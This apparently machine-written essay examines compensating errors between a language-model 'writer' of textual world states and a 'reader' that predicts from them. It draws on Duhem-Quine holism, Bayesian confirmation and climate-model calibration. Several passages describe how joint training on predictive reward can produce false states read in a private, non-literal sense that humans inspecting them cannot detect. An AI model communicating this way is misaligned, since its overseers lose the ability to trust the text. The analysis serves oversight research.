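# Compensating errors between a textual state and the predictor that reads it

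## A state written in words, its reader, and three ways errors cancel

A textual state is a description of the current situation, in ordinary language or simple readable facts, that a computer program uses to predict what will happen next. That program is called the reader, and the program that produces the description from a record of observations is called the writer. The two may be separate, or one language model may do both jobs under different instructions. Such a system contains compensating errors when the description is false and the reader does not use its sentences in their ordinary sense, but the predictions are still right. Checking only the predictions does not reveal these errors, which mislead anyone who reads the description to learn about the situation.

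A language model is a program that estimates what text is likely to follow a given stretch of text, and can therefore write. Its output depends on a very large set of internal numbers, which training adjusts to improve the output on some measure. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, the model makes several attempts, a scoring rule grades each one, and the training procedure makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. If the rule grades only the reader's predictions, the writer is rewarded for text that helps the reader, whether or not that text is true.

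The arrangement comes from the state-space model in statistics, in which a hidden state changes from one moment to the next according to a transition rule, and an emission rule links each state to what an observer sees. *State-Space Modeling in Natural Language* keeps this structure but makes the hidden state a short description in plain words and uses a language model for both rules. Its preliminary experiments concern disease progression in clinical notes and relations between countries in news articles.

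Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, built a version for text adventure games, in which a player types commands such as "go east" and the game replies in prose. One language model has three roles. It reads the game so far and writes a list of facts, for example that the fridge is closed. It then updates the list for the player's next command, and uses the updated list and the command to write the reply the game should give. Once it has written the first list, the model no longer sees the record of the game, a restriction Gao and colleagues call strict mediation. Without this restriction, the reader has a bypass, a way to get information about the past without going through the state.

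*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the same setup to education. The writer condenses a student's past answers into a paragraph about what the student has mastered and where the student goes wrong, and the reader uses only that paragraph to estimate whether the student will answer a new question correctly. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar setup for decisions instead of predictions. At every step of a game, a model rewrites a summary of what it knows and then uses the summary to choose its next move.

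A written state is appealing partly because it gives a language model less to process. Without one, the model has to process the full history again at each step, and that history grows long when a system acts over many steps. Singh (2026) describes the ideal replacement for the history as a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states of the environment given everything seen and done so far. A written summary approximates this distribution in words. After twenty steps, the summaries that Lidayan and colleagues collected from three models averaged between 21% and 52% of the length of the full history.

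A list of numbers could save just as much space, and older systems use one, but a person can read a state written in words. *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict how an environment will respond to actions, says natural language allows "straightforward inspection" of the predicted state and correction by a human. Berthon and van der Schaar want teachers to be able to edit the paragraph about a student before the reader receives it, for example to add a misconception noticed in class. They suggest the same design for medicine, where a written description of a patient would be used to forecast outcomes and would stay open to audit. All of these uses depend on the text being true, which nobody expects of a list of internal numbers. A teacher who reads that a student cannot subtract will act on that claim.

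### Readable, true, sufficient, literally read

Advocates of textual states tend to conflate four properties, though a state and its reader can have some of them without the others. A state is readable if a competent speaker can understand it, and true if what that speaker understands from it matches the situation. It is predictively sufficient if it keeps everything in the history that helps to predict the next observation. The fourth property, literal reading, belongs to the reader. A literal reader uses the sentences of the state in the sense a competent human speaker would give them.

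A readable state can be false, and this is the easiest of these gaps to document. Lidayan and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 through five games and simulated conversations, and found every model's summaries intelligible. Some summaries contained reasoning mistakes, such as the assumption that a secret code could not repeat a character, and others included moves that nobody had made. Once an error entered a summary, it passed into later ones, because the model no longer had the history to check against. All three models are now old, and newer ones may well err less often. The errors in these games did not cancel. The model that wrote a false summary then acted on it, and success rates were as much as 58% lower than in play with the full history.

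Gao and colleagues give an example in which the state contains a false entry but the prediction is partly correct. The player has walked from a bathroom into a corridor and looks around. The state correctly places the player in the corridor, but it also contains the entry "fried(cookbook)", which in the game means that someone has cooked the cookbook on a stove. Another entry, "on(toilet)", omits what is on the toilet, so it may not even be readable. From this state, the model predicts a description of a corridor, but it invents a light bulb and leaves out a patio door. The cookbook entry did not stop the model from naming the right room, though one example cannot show whether the model ignored the entry or used it in some other way.

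Sufficiency has an exact definition, which Gao and colleagues give as an equation. Write *h* for the history, *a* for the next action, *s* for the state and *o* for the next observation. The state is sufficient if

p(*o* | *h*, *a*) = p(*o* | *s*, *a*)

for every history and every action. In words: once the state is known, the history adds nothing to the forecast. Under strict mediation, they prove, perfect prediction requires a state with this property. But the equation compares probabilities, and the meaning of *s* appears nowhere in it. A state in cipher satisfies it as long as different ciphers mark the histories that call for different forecasts. Conversely, the sentence "the door is made of oak" may be perfectly true and of no help to anyone who wants to know whether the door will open.

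Berthon and van der Schaar do not always distinguish faithful summaries from predictive ones. They write that their design "ensures faithful summaries through a closed-loop decoding objective", but that objective penalizes summaries that do not predict. Their experiment allows faithfulness to be checked separately, because they used simulated students whose mastered skills and misconceptions they had set. They trained a writer on 800 of these students, with the reader's accuracy on 20 unseen questions per student as the reward. On students outside the training set, accuracy rose, and so did the agreement between the summaries and the students' true knowledge, as judged by another language model, GPT-5. However, the number of misconceptions wrongly attributed to students did not change significantly. Rewarding prediction evidently made the summaries more truthful in some respects but did little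 to reduce this type of error. It probably helped that the reader was an ordinary language model that the experimenters did not train, so it could not learn unusual meanings for the writer's words.

Training both together removes that safeguard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe another model's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from those words. The paper notes that nothing in this objective requires the text's meaning to relate to the activity it describes, though other measures keep the text readable in practice.

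### Four pairs and a door

An invented example shows how the errors of a false state and a non-literal reader can cancel. A system has to predict whether a door will open. In 100 training cases, the door is locked in 80 and unlocked in 20, and the writer's observations always show which. The textual state opens with a headline, either "The door is locked" or "The door is unlocked". Below it, a log entry describes the last time somebody tried the handle, and this entry correctly indicates whether the door is locked in 95 cases out of 100. The reader sees only the state.

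If a writer's headline is always true and the reader takes it literally, this literal pair is right in all 100 cases. Berthon and van der Schaar came close to this when they gave the language model GPT-4o correct descriptions of their simulated students. It predicted 98% of the answers correctly without any training on the task.

Suppose the writer now puts the opposite of the truth in every headline and leaves the log entry unchanged. A literal reader would go by the headline and get all 100 cases wrong. That would make the error in the text obvious, but three other kinds of reader would hide it.

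An ignoring reader does not use the false content. In this example it answers "locked" whatever the state contains, so it is right about the 80 locked doors and wrong about every unlocked one. Training can produce such a reader even when the procedure has no fault, because always giving the majority answer already earns most of the available reward.

A repairing reader overrides the false content with other information. Here it relies on the log entry and is right 95 times. People do something similar when they use the rest of the page to work out what a misprinted sentence should have been. The information can also come from outside the state. A language model has learned a good deal about doors and buildings from its training, and in a system with a bypass it can consult the history too.

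A reinterpreting reader uses the false content in a different sense. It takes "locked" to mean unlocked and "unlocked" to mean locked, and is right in all 100 cases.

| Pair | Headline | What the reader does | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Always true | Takes the headline in its ordinary sense | 100% |
| Ignoring | Always false | Answers "locked" every time | 80% |
| Repairing | Always false | Goes by the log entry | 95% |
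| Reinterpreting | Always false | Inverts the headline | 100% |

Truth, as defined above, depends on the ordinary sense of the sentences, whatever sense the reader has learned to give them, because people inspecting the state will read it as ordinary English. The reinterpreting pair could also be described as making no error, since writer and reader share a private language in which "locked" means unlocked and every headline is true. That description is reasonable for someone who wants only the forecast, but not for someone who wanted a state in words so that people could inspect it.

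The reinterpreting pair's inverted headline is false every time, but it is predictively sufficient as well as readable. On a question with two possible answers, a source that is always wrong carries exactly as much information as one that is always right, because a reader who knows it is inverted can recover the right answer. A headline that was wrong at random half the time would contain more truth but be far worse for prediction.

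Accuracy therefore does not rank the pairs by the truth of their states. The literal pair and the reinterpreting pair both score 100%, though the headlines are always true in the first and always false in the second. The three pairs with false headlines receive identical text, so their scores of 80%, 95% and 100% differ only because of their readers. A middling score also does not reveal which kind of fault produced it. A literal reader would score 80% if its headlines were false in 20 cases out of 100, and 95% if they were false in 5, the same as the repairing reader, whose headlines are never true. A fixed answer also scores 80%, so that score justifies some suspicion but no firmer conclusion.

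Real readers are unlikely to fit these categories neatly. A single model might correct for a false headline when the log entry is clear and give the most common answer when it is unclear, and its overall accuracy would combine the two behaviors. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not help, because each pair's score would stay about the same. If accuracy on such cases cannot distinguish the literal pair from the reinterpreting pair, what other test could?

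## What a successful prediction confirms: Duhem, Quine and their critics

Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about what a prediction tests, mostly with failed predictions in mind. The classic argument comes from Pierre Duhem (1861–1916), a French physicist who also wrote on the history and philosophy of physics. *Holism a century ago* (Brenner, 1990) dates the first publication of its basic idea to 1894. Duhem developed the argument fully in a 1906 book, translated into English as *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1954). He wanted to know which assumption a physicist should give up when a prediction fails. Successful predictions are the harder case for a textual state and its reader.

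### Duhem's group of hypotheses

In the chapter *Physical Theory and Experiment* (reprinted in 1976), Duhem argues that a physicist cannot even read an instrument without relying on theory. A thermometer reading means something only to someone who accepts the physics behind the thermometer. Any prediction about what an instrument will show therefore depends on both the claim being tested and other claims, which philosophers call auxiliary assumptions.

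One of his examples is Otto Wiener's attempt to refute Franz Neumann's proposal that the vibrations in a polarized ray run parallel to its plane of polarization. Wiener reasoned that if Neumann was right, a suitably polarized beam reflected at 45 degrees from a glass plate should interfere with the incoming beam and produce alternating dark and light bands parallel to the glass. He ran the experiment, found no such bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong.

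But the bands do not follow from Neumann's proposition alone. Wiener also assumed that light consists of simple periodic vibrations at right angles to the ray, that the average kinetic energy of the vibrations measures the brightness of the light, and that the chemical change in a photographic plate shows how bright the light was. An error in any of these assumptions could explain the missing bands. Henri Poincaré showed that the experiment no longer contradicts Neumann if brightness is measured by the average potential energy of the vibrating medium instead of the kinetic energy. This changes only the rule for interpreting the photographic plate.

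Suppose that a hypothesis H and an auxiliary assumption A together imply an observation E. If E does not occur, H and A cannot both be true. Logic does not settle which of them is false, and Duhem thought that physicists had to use good sense to decide. *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) separates two claims in Duhem's summary. The first is that a physicist can test only a group of hypotheses, never an isolated one, and it applies to successful predictions as well as failed ones. The second is that a failed prediction does not identify which member of the group has to change.

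### How large is the group?

The American logician W. V. O. Quine took the idea much further. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he attacked the belief that each meaningful statement is equivalent to one built from terms that refer to immediate experience. If that were right, each statement would have its own experiences that counted for or against it. Quine held that statements can be tested against experience only as a group, and that the group includes everything a person believes, even logic and mathematics. He wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one makes drastic enough adjustments elsewhere.

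The common label "Duhem–Quine thesis" hides the difference between these positions. Donald Gillies treats them as two theses and suggests keeping the joint name for a third that combines elements of both. It helps to separate them by strength:

- The weaker thesis is that a failed prediction refutes the group, and that logic alone does not identify the false member.
- The stronger thesis is that anyone can keep any hypothesis, whatever the evidence, by changing something else.

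Ariew's *Duhem thesis* describes how sociologists of science assumed the stronger thesis and concluded that only social factors could explain why scientists accept one theory over another.

Adolf Grünbaum attacked the stronger thesis in the early 1960s, objecting that nobody had proved that a suitable replacement for A always exists. A guaranteed rescue may also be trivial. For example, one can keep the sentence "ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans" by using "ordinary buttermilk" as a name for arsenic, but the sentence then no longer makes its original claim. Quine replied in a letter that he found the criticism persuasive, and that the thesis as he had used it was probably trivial.

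Duhem's defenders answered that Grünbaum had the wrong target. Larry Laudan argued in 1965 that Duhem held only the weaker thesis, and Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, likewise concluded that being unable to refute an isolated hypothesis conclusively does not mean that one can always save it. Laudan later criticized the stronger thesis, arguing that keeping a hypothesis is not reasonable just because logic permits it. This is surely right, although it leaves open what does make it reasonable.

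For textual states the stronger thesis is false, at least under strict mediation, where the reader has no other record of the past. If the whole state for each of the 100 doors in the earlier example is the sentence "The door is locked", the state is false for the 20 unlocked doors, and no way of reading it can distinguish them from the other 80. A reader can compensate for a false state only if the state still differs between cases that require different predictions.

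Grünbaum's trivial rescue, however, is a serious possibility here. He could dismiss the reading of "buttermilk" as arsenic because no competent speaker uses the word that way, but a reader that learns its use of words from a training reward need not follow ordinary usage. The reinterpreting reader in the door example changes the meaning of "locked" in the same way that Grünbaum's imaginary speaker changes the meaning of "buttermilk".

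### From blame to credit

Two claims about a textual state and its reader form a small group of hypotheses in Duhem's sense. H is the claim that the state is true, and A is the claim that the reader reads it literally and competently. Together they lead us to expect an accurate prediction. Duhem's question is whether to blame H or A when the prediction is wrong. Which of them to credit when it is right is even harder to settle by logic. When H and A strictly imply the prediction, a failure rules out the case in which both are true, but a success rules out none of the four combinations of true and false.

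Duhem saw that the argument also applies to successful predictions. Astronomers test Newton's theory of gravitation by calculating how the planets disturb one another's orbits and comparing the results with observations. He writes that this comparison involves every part of the theory at once, together with the principles of dynamics and the optics that justify trusting a telescope. When the calculations match the observations, the agreement supports all of these jointly.

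Duhem also rejected the idea that a hypothesis could be established by elimination. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault found that light is slower in water, which many physicists took as proof that light is a wave. Duhem objected that this follows only if no third possibility exists, and James Clerk Maxwell had already supplied one by treating light as an electrical disturbance. A similar mistake is easy to make with a textual state. A correct prediction counts heavily against the hypothesis that the state is false and the predictor reads it literally, but it doesn't establish that the state is true and read literally, because the predictor may be compensating for errors in the state.

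The Moon's motion appeared to speed up slowly over the centuries, and Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for the effect. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, writes that scientists regarded this as a great triumph for the theory. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected calculation no longer matched the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption, which had seemed plausible until then, that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter. Laplace's mistake had compensated for the influences he left out. The original agreement had therefore seemed to support the theory, the mathematics and the neglect of friction, when only the theory merited that support.

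Support for a group of claims does not automatically pass to each claim in the group. Philosophers usually approach this through the problem of irrelevant conjunction. Suppose that a theory counts as supported whenever something it implies turns out to be true, and that Newton's theory implies an eclipse at noon tomorrow. Newton's theory combined with the claim that the Moon is made of cheese implies the same eclipse, so the eclipse would support the combination. If support passed from the combination to each of its parts, the eclipse would also be evidence that the Moon is made of cheese.

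Most philosophers accept the first step and reject the second. The combination becomes more probable because one of its parts does, while the claim about cheese stays as improbable as it was. Critics of Quine such as Grünbaum take this to show that evidence can support part of a theory without supporting all of it equally. H and A are somewhat different, since a literal reader needs the state and neither claim is irrelevant to the prediction in the way the claim about cheese is. But here too, evidence can support the combination without supporting each part equally, and a calculation shows how large the difference can be.

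### One success in numbers

Bayesians, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, represent beliefs as probabilities and revise them when evidence comes in. The probability of a claim before the evidence is its prior. Bayes's theorem gives the revised probability:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not-H) P(not-H)]

P(H | E) is the probability of H given the evidence E. The theorem compares how likely E is if H is true with how likely it is if H is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the probability of H unchanged.

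An example with invented figures applies this to a textual state. The state has a prior probability of 0.5 of being true, independent of the type of reader. The reader has a prior probability of 0.6 of being literal and is otherwise compensating. A literal reader predicts correctly with probability 0.95 from a true state and 0.1 from a false one. A compensating reader predicts correctly with probability 0.9 whether the state is true or false. The reader then makes one correct prediction.

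| State | Reader | Probability before | Chance of success | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Literal | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| True | Compensating | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| False | Literal | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| False | Compensating | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The success has raised the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.69, the sum of the two rows with a true state. It has also raised the probability of "H and A" from 0.30 to 0.42. But the probability of A, that the reader is literal, has fallen from 0.60 to 0.47, and the probability that the reader compensates has risen from 0.40 to 0.53. One correct prediction has therefore supported the pair of claims while counting against one of them. This happens because a compensating reader succeeds nine times in ten whatever the state is like, while a literal reader does so only if the state is true, which had a probability of only 0.5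 beforehand.

How far a success supports H depends a lot on what one already believes about the reader. The same success raises the probability of H to 0.90 if the prior for a literal reader is 0.99, but only to 0.52, which is hardly a change, if that prior is 0.1. Someone who reports that accurate predictions show the state to be true is in effect assuming a prior close to 0.99.

In this example, the literal reader with a true state is slightly more accurate than the compensating reader, 0.95 against 0.90, and a long enough series of predictions from the same state would eventually reveal the difference. Suppose instead that the two are equally accurate. Further successes can then eliminate only the literal reader with a false state, and the probability of H approaches a ceiling of 0.5 / (1 − *l*/2), where *l* is the prior for a literal reader. The ceiling is 0.71 for *l* = 0.6 and 0.53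 for *l* = 0.1.

Harder predictions do not remove the ceiling either. Dorling notes that precision normally gives the exact sciences an advantage: if Laplace's calculation had been right, agreement with only a 1 in 20 chance of arising by accident would have counted about twenty times more strongly for his theory. In the example, lowering the literal reader's chance of success with a false state from 0.1 to 0.01 makes lucky guesses rarer, but one success then raises the probability of H to only 0.72 instead of 0.69. Precision does little to rule out the compensating reader's successes, because they are not luck.

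A failure would be far more informative. With the original figures, a single wrong prediction lowers the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.11 and raises the probability of a literal reader from 0.6 to 0.88. Duhem's original problem looks rather mild here, though partly because the example has no incompetent readers. If some readers made mistakes even when the state was true, some of the blame for a failure would shift from the state to the reader.

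### When the writer and the reader have trained together

The calculation so far assumed that whether the state is true is independent of the reader's tendencies. That may be roughly fair for a reader that existed before the writer and never changed, but it is a poor assumption when both have learned from the same reward.

Dorling makes the same assumption about his theory and its auxiliary, and remarks that it will generally not hold after the evidence is observed. The table above shows why. Before the success, the reader had a 0.40 chance of compensating whether the state was true or false. Afterward, the chance depends on whether the state is true. It is almost unchanged at 0.39 if the state is true, but rises to 0.86 if the state is false, because a literal reader's prediction from a false state would probably have failed.

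Training for predictive accuracy applies this kind of selection repeatedly. It keeps adjustments that lead to correct predictions and discards the rest, so by the end, a system that writes a false state very likely also has a reader that compensates for the error. Another correct prediction is then weak evidence that the state is true, because the system would probably predict correctly either way.

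Ignoring this connection leads to overconfidence even on the second success. The correct calculation raises the probability of H from 0.69 to 0.72. Using the updated probabilities, 0.69 for a true state and 0.47 for a literal reader, but again treating the two as independent would raise it to 0.80.

Selection is only part of the problem, because in joint training the reader also adapts to whatever the writer produces. If the writer consistently misuses a word, the reader will tend to learn the misuse. Using one model in both roles, as Gao and colleagues did for their text games, also links the two roles' errors, since any misunderstanding the model has can affect both the writing and the reading.

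Freezing the reader, as Berthon and van der Schaar did, does not restore full independence, because the writer still adapts to the reader. If some kind of statement does not affect the frozen reader's predictions, the reward does not train the writer to get such statements right.

### Can probabilities settle where the blame lies?

Bayesians developed this way of reasoning for failed predictions, and the best-known case is Dorling's analysis of the Moon. He tried to reconstruct the beliefs of a typical mid-nineteenth-century astronomer when Adams's correction turned a successful prediction into a failed one. He gave Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the assumption of negligible friction a prior of 0.6. He also estimated that only about 2% of the rivals to Newton's theory, weighted by how seriously astronomers took them, would have explained the Moon's motion while still assuming negligible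 friction.

After the failure, the probability of Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while the probability that friction is negligible falls from 0.6 to 0.003. On Dorling's account, astronomers who kept the theory and blamed the auxiliary assumption therefore reasoned well, even though they might look dogmatic.

Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, replied that the Bayesian approach solves only a "homework problem", in which Bayesians start with a historical verdict and find probabilities that produce it. She pointed out that if the theory and the auxiliary swap roles in those probabilities, the same procedure implies that the theory is at fault. The calculation records what someone believed and does not establish which hypothesis is at fault.

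Dorling's paper already contains a partial answer, because he had tried swapping only the priors. With priors of 0.6 for Newton's theory and 0.9 for negligible friction, the probability of the theory falls only to 0.56, while that of the friction assumption still drops to 0.067. The result depends mainly on whether the rivals to each hypothesis could have explained the evidence. Mayo's reversal swaps that judgment too, so both calculations are correct. They disagree about whether anyone has good grounds for a figure such as 2%, and Mayo admitted that she had no idea how to assign some of the odds Dorling asked for.

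The corresponding figure for a textual state is the probability that the prediction would have succeeded if the state were false. An astronomer testing Newton's theory could at least survey the known rivals and work out what they implied, but nobody can derive this probability from first principles for a newly trained reader, or infer it from the success alone.

A different objection came from within the Bayesian camp. Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argued that the standard solution begs the question against anyone who thinks that the problem has no solution. He proposed to isolate the effect of learning just one thing, that the theory and the auxiliary are not both true. For a theory T and an auxiliary A that implied a prediction which failed, this gives

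P(T | not both) = P(T) × [1 − P(A | T)] / [1 − P(T) P(A | T)]

With Dorling's priors and assuming independence, the probability of the theory falls from 0.9 to 0.78 and that of the auxiliary from 0.6 to 0.13. The formula is attractive because it needs no estimate of how well rival theories would have done.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that the simplification behind Strevens's analysis is much stronger than it looks. For example, with Dorling's reversed priors of 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary, Strevens's formula puts most of the blame on the theory, lowering its probability to 0.13 and the auxiliary's only to 0.78. The full calculation puts most of the blame on the auxiliary. This is because the Moon's observed motion showed that the two assumptions could not both be true, but also fitted the presence of friction and did not fit most rival theories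 of gravitation.

Strevens's shortcut has no counterpart for successful predictions, because a failure can establish that at least one of two assumptions is false, but a success does not establish that both are true. Apportioning credit for a success requires estimating how often a false state would have led to one. Bayesian reasoning is still useful for showing which estimate matters and how much depends on it. Hartmann (2024), who considers Bayesianism a progressive program for the methodology of science, also doubts Dorling's reconstruction as history.

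### Testing the assumptions one at a time

Mayo proposes testing the auxiliary separately instead of weighing the hypotheses against each other. A scientist may believe that an auxiliary is to blame, but needs positive evidence from a procedure reliable enough to have exposed the mistake if there was one. The scientist's confidence in the main theory is irrelevant. She calls this approach error statistics because it uses probability to describe how often a test procedure goes wrong, whereas Bayesians use it to describe degrees of belief.

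By this standard, predictive accuracy is a poor test of whether a state is true. In the example with a prior of 0.6 for a literal reader, a false state leads to a correct prediction 42% of the time. A better procedure would test the reader separately, using states whose truth the experimenter already knows. Berthon and van der Schaar's test of GPT-4o with correct descriptions of simulated students is a step in that direction, and it is good evidence that the model is competent. It is weaker evidence that the model reads literally, because a reader that repairs false descriptions might do just as well with true ones. To distinguish a literal reader from one that makes repairs, an experimenter would also have to supply false descriptions and check whether the predictions go wrong in the way those descriptions imply.

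Grünbaum had argued similarly against Duhem, using an example from geometry. To find out whether a region of space is Euclidean, a physicist needs undistorted measuring rods. Heat would stretch rods of different materials by different amounts, so if the rods agree wherever the physicist carries them, the auxiliary assumption that they are undistorted is very probable, though not certain. A surprising measurement then counts against the assumed geometry. This concedes something to Duhem, who denied that refutation could be conclusive, but high probability is usually enough for an engineer.

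Clark Glymour proposed another approach, which he called bootstrapping, in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). On his account, evidence supports a hypothesis if one can use other parts of the theory to calculate an instance of the hypothesis from the evidence, and if the same calculation could have produced a counterexample from different evidence. In the door example, this might work as follows. Suppose the headline is "The door is unlocked" and the door does not open when somebody tries it. If we assume that only locked doors fail to open, we can calculate that the door was locked, which contradicts the headline. This calculation does not involve the reader, so the way it interprets headlines cannot mask the error. The test finds a false headline in every case for the reinterpreting pair, even though that pair scores 100%.

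Bootstrapping depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as the assumption that a door that won't open isn't jammed. Glymour proposed testing each assumption with the help of others, so that an error in one is more likely to be found. David Christensen objected in 1983 that a careful choice of auxiliaries still allowed evidence to support hypotheses it had nothing to do with, and Glymour revised his definition in response. The dispute matters less for doors, where the effect of a lock is well understood, than for a sentence such as "the student lacks confidence with fractions", where no simple rule leads back from an answer to the claim.

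Duhem would probably have been skeptical of all these proposals. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer what is wrong from symptoms that affect the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. An AI system is in some ways more like the watch. Engineers can remove the reader and give it other states, and they can show the state to people who have never seen the reader.

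A reader that has only worked with one writer may have adapted to that writer, whereas the parts of a watch do not change shape to fit one another while it runs. Such a reader may treat an experimenter's sentences differently from the writer's, so a test with outside sentences might not reveal compensation that occurs in normal use. Climate modelers have a similar problem, since they adjust the parts of a model until the whole agrees with the weather record.

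## Compensating errors in climate models, hydrology and calibration

A climate model consists of many smaller models of things like clouds, oceans and ice, and errors in two of them can offset each other. The best-known example involves climate sensitivity and forcing. Climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square meter, that makes the planet warm or cool. Greenhouse gases have a positive forcing. Aerosols, which are fine particles from burning fuel and other sources, mostly have a negative one because they reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter. Scientists are much less sure of the forcing from aerosols than from greenhouse gases, which leaves room for an error in aerosol forcing to offset an error in climate sensitivity.

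### The same warming for different reasons

Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, compared model simulations of twentieth-century climate. The total forcing from human activity differed between models by a factor of two, and models with a high sensitivity tended to have a low forcing. Much of the difference came from aerosol forcing, which varied threefold between models. The sample was small. A figure caption reproduced in the blog post *Kiehl (2007) on Tuning GCMs* (2007) lists nine coupled atmosphere-ocean models and two simpler ones.

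Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, explains the trade-off with an equation that can be rearranged as

*T* = *S* × (*F* − *Q*)

*T* is the warming so far, *S* the eventual warming per unit of forcing, *F* the total forcing and *Q* the heat still flowing into the ocean. Knutti uses observed values of 0.7°C for *T* and 0.7 watts per square meter for *Q*. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square meter, so a model with a climate sensitivity of 2°C needs a forcing of 2.0 watts per square meter to produce the observed warming. A model with a sensitivity of 4.5°C needs only 1.3. Both match the record, but their predictions of the eventual warming from doubling carbon dioxide differ by 2.5°C.

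Kiehl found the trade-off by comparing models, and it would have been hard to see in any one of them. His comparison implies that some of the models were wrong about sensitivity, forcing or both, but it does not show which models were wrong or which quantity they had wrong.

Knutti found a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and forcing in a newer set of models, and thought it unlikely to be due to chance. Modelers know how much the planet has warmed, which can unintentionally influence their choice of cloud scheme or aerosol data. Stephen Schwartz and colleagues had warned in 2007 that the close agreement with the record gave a false sense of certainty. Knutti replied that the correlation is harmless if scientists treat the past warming as something the models were fitted to rather than as an independent test. That seems right, but it means the agreement is poor evidence for any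 particular value of sensitivity.

Other measurements can sometimes separate effects that offset each other in the global average. Aerosols are concentrated in the Northern Hemisphere, so a model in which a strong aerosol effect offsets a high sensitivity should cool the two hemispheres unequally. *Compensation between cloud feedback + ECS and aerosol-cloud forcing in CMIP6 models* (Lewis, 2021) quotes Wang and colleagues, who reported this in models from around 2020. The models with strong warming from clouds matched the observed average global temperature, but not how the difference between the hemispheres changed over time.

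### An ice age without the compensation

The Community Earth System Model version 2 (CESM2) reproduces twentieth-century warming well. Its climate sensitivity is above 5°C, whereas earlier versions ranged from 2°C to 4°C. Modelers had adjusted the effect of aerosols on clouds during development to match the twentieth-century temperature record, so the match is not evidence that the high sensitivity is correct.

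*Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model Version 2* (Zhu et al., 2021) tested the model on the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. The model simulated a climate more than 11°C colder than before industrialization, while estimates from geological evidence put the cooling at between 4.4°C and 6.8°C. The researchers concluded that the model's climate sensitivity was too high and that it probably overestimated future warming.

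The ice age was a good test because it removed the compensation. In the twentieth century, a model that warms too much in response to greenhouse gases can still match the observed warming if aerosols cool it too much. In these experiments, the ice-age simulation had less carbon dioxide and large ice sheets, but the same aerosol emissions as the preindustrial simulation it was compared with. An exaggerated response to industrial aerosols therefore could not offset the high sensitivity, which made the simulated ice age too cold.

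Compensating errors are not always large enough to hide a model's high sensitivity. Golaz's *ECS > 5 K; a tale of two models* compares CESM2 with a close relative, E3SMv1. Both have sensitivities above 5°C, but CESM2 follows the historical temperature record much more accurately.

In *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2*, Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022) looked for the source of the error by replacing the new cloud schemes one at a time with those of the previous version. They used a coarser version of the model to save computing time and ran each ice-age simulation for 100 years, which was not always long enough for the temperature to settle. They measured each version's climate sensitivity with a simplified ocean, which gives somewhat higher values for CESM2 than the full model does.

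| Version of the model | Ice-age cooling | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| CESM2, unchanged | 9.0°C | 6.1°C |
| All old cloud schemes | 6.3°C | 3.7°C |
| Old turbulence scheme | 8.9°C | 6.2°C |
| Old cloud microphysics | 6.3°C | 4.3°C |
| Old ice-formation scheme | 5.9°C | 3.8°C |
| New schemes, ice limit removed | 6.8°C | 5.0°C |
| New schemes, shorter time steps | 8.2°C | 4.8°C |
| New schemes, both changes | 6.4°C | 4.0°C |

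Restoring the old turbulence scheme made almost no difference, while restoring either the old microphysics (the rules for how droplets and ice crystals form and grow) or the old way of forming ice removed most of the excess cooling. But the researchers wanted to keep the new schemes because they were based on better physics. They examined the microphysics and found a limit on the number of ice crystals in a cloud. Programmers had written it for an earlier scheme and had not updated it when a new way of forming ice was added.

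Removing the limit reduced the cooling to 6.8°C, at the edge of the geological range, but it also produced about ten times as many ice crystals as researchers had observed in some clouds. The team then calculated the microphysics every 75 seconds instead of every 600, which reduced the number of crystals and weakened the response of clouds to warming.

With both changes and some minor tuning, the full model's sensitivity fell from 5.3°C to 3.9°C. The cooling effect of aerosols through clouds also fell, from 1.7 to 1.3 watts per square meter, and the new version reproduced the historical warming about as well as the old one. This comes close to showing that the old version's errors in sensitivity and aerosol cooling had cancelled. It also suggests that the two errors were not independent. Knutti had speculated in 2008 that they might be linked, because both depend on how a model represents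 clouds.

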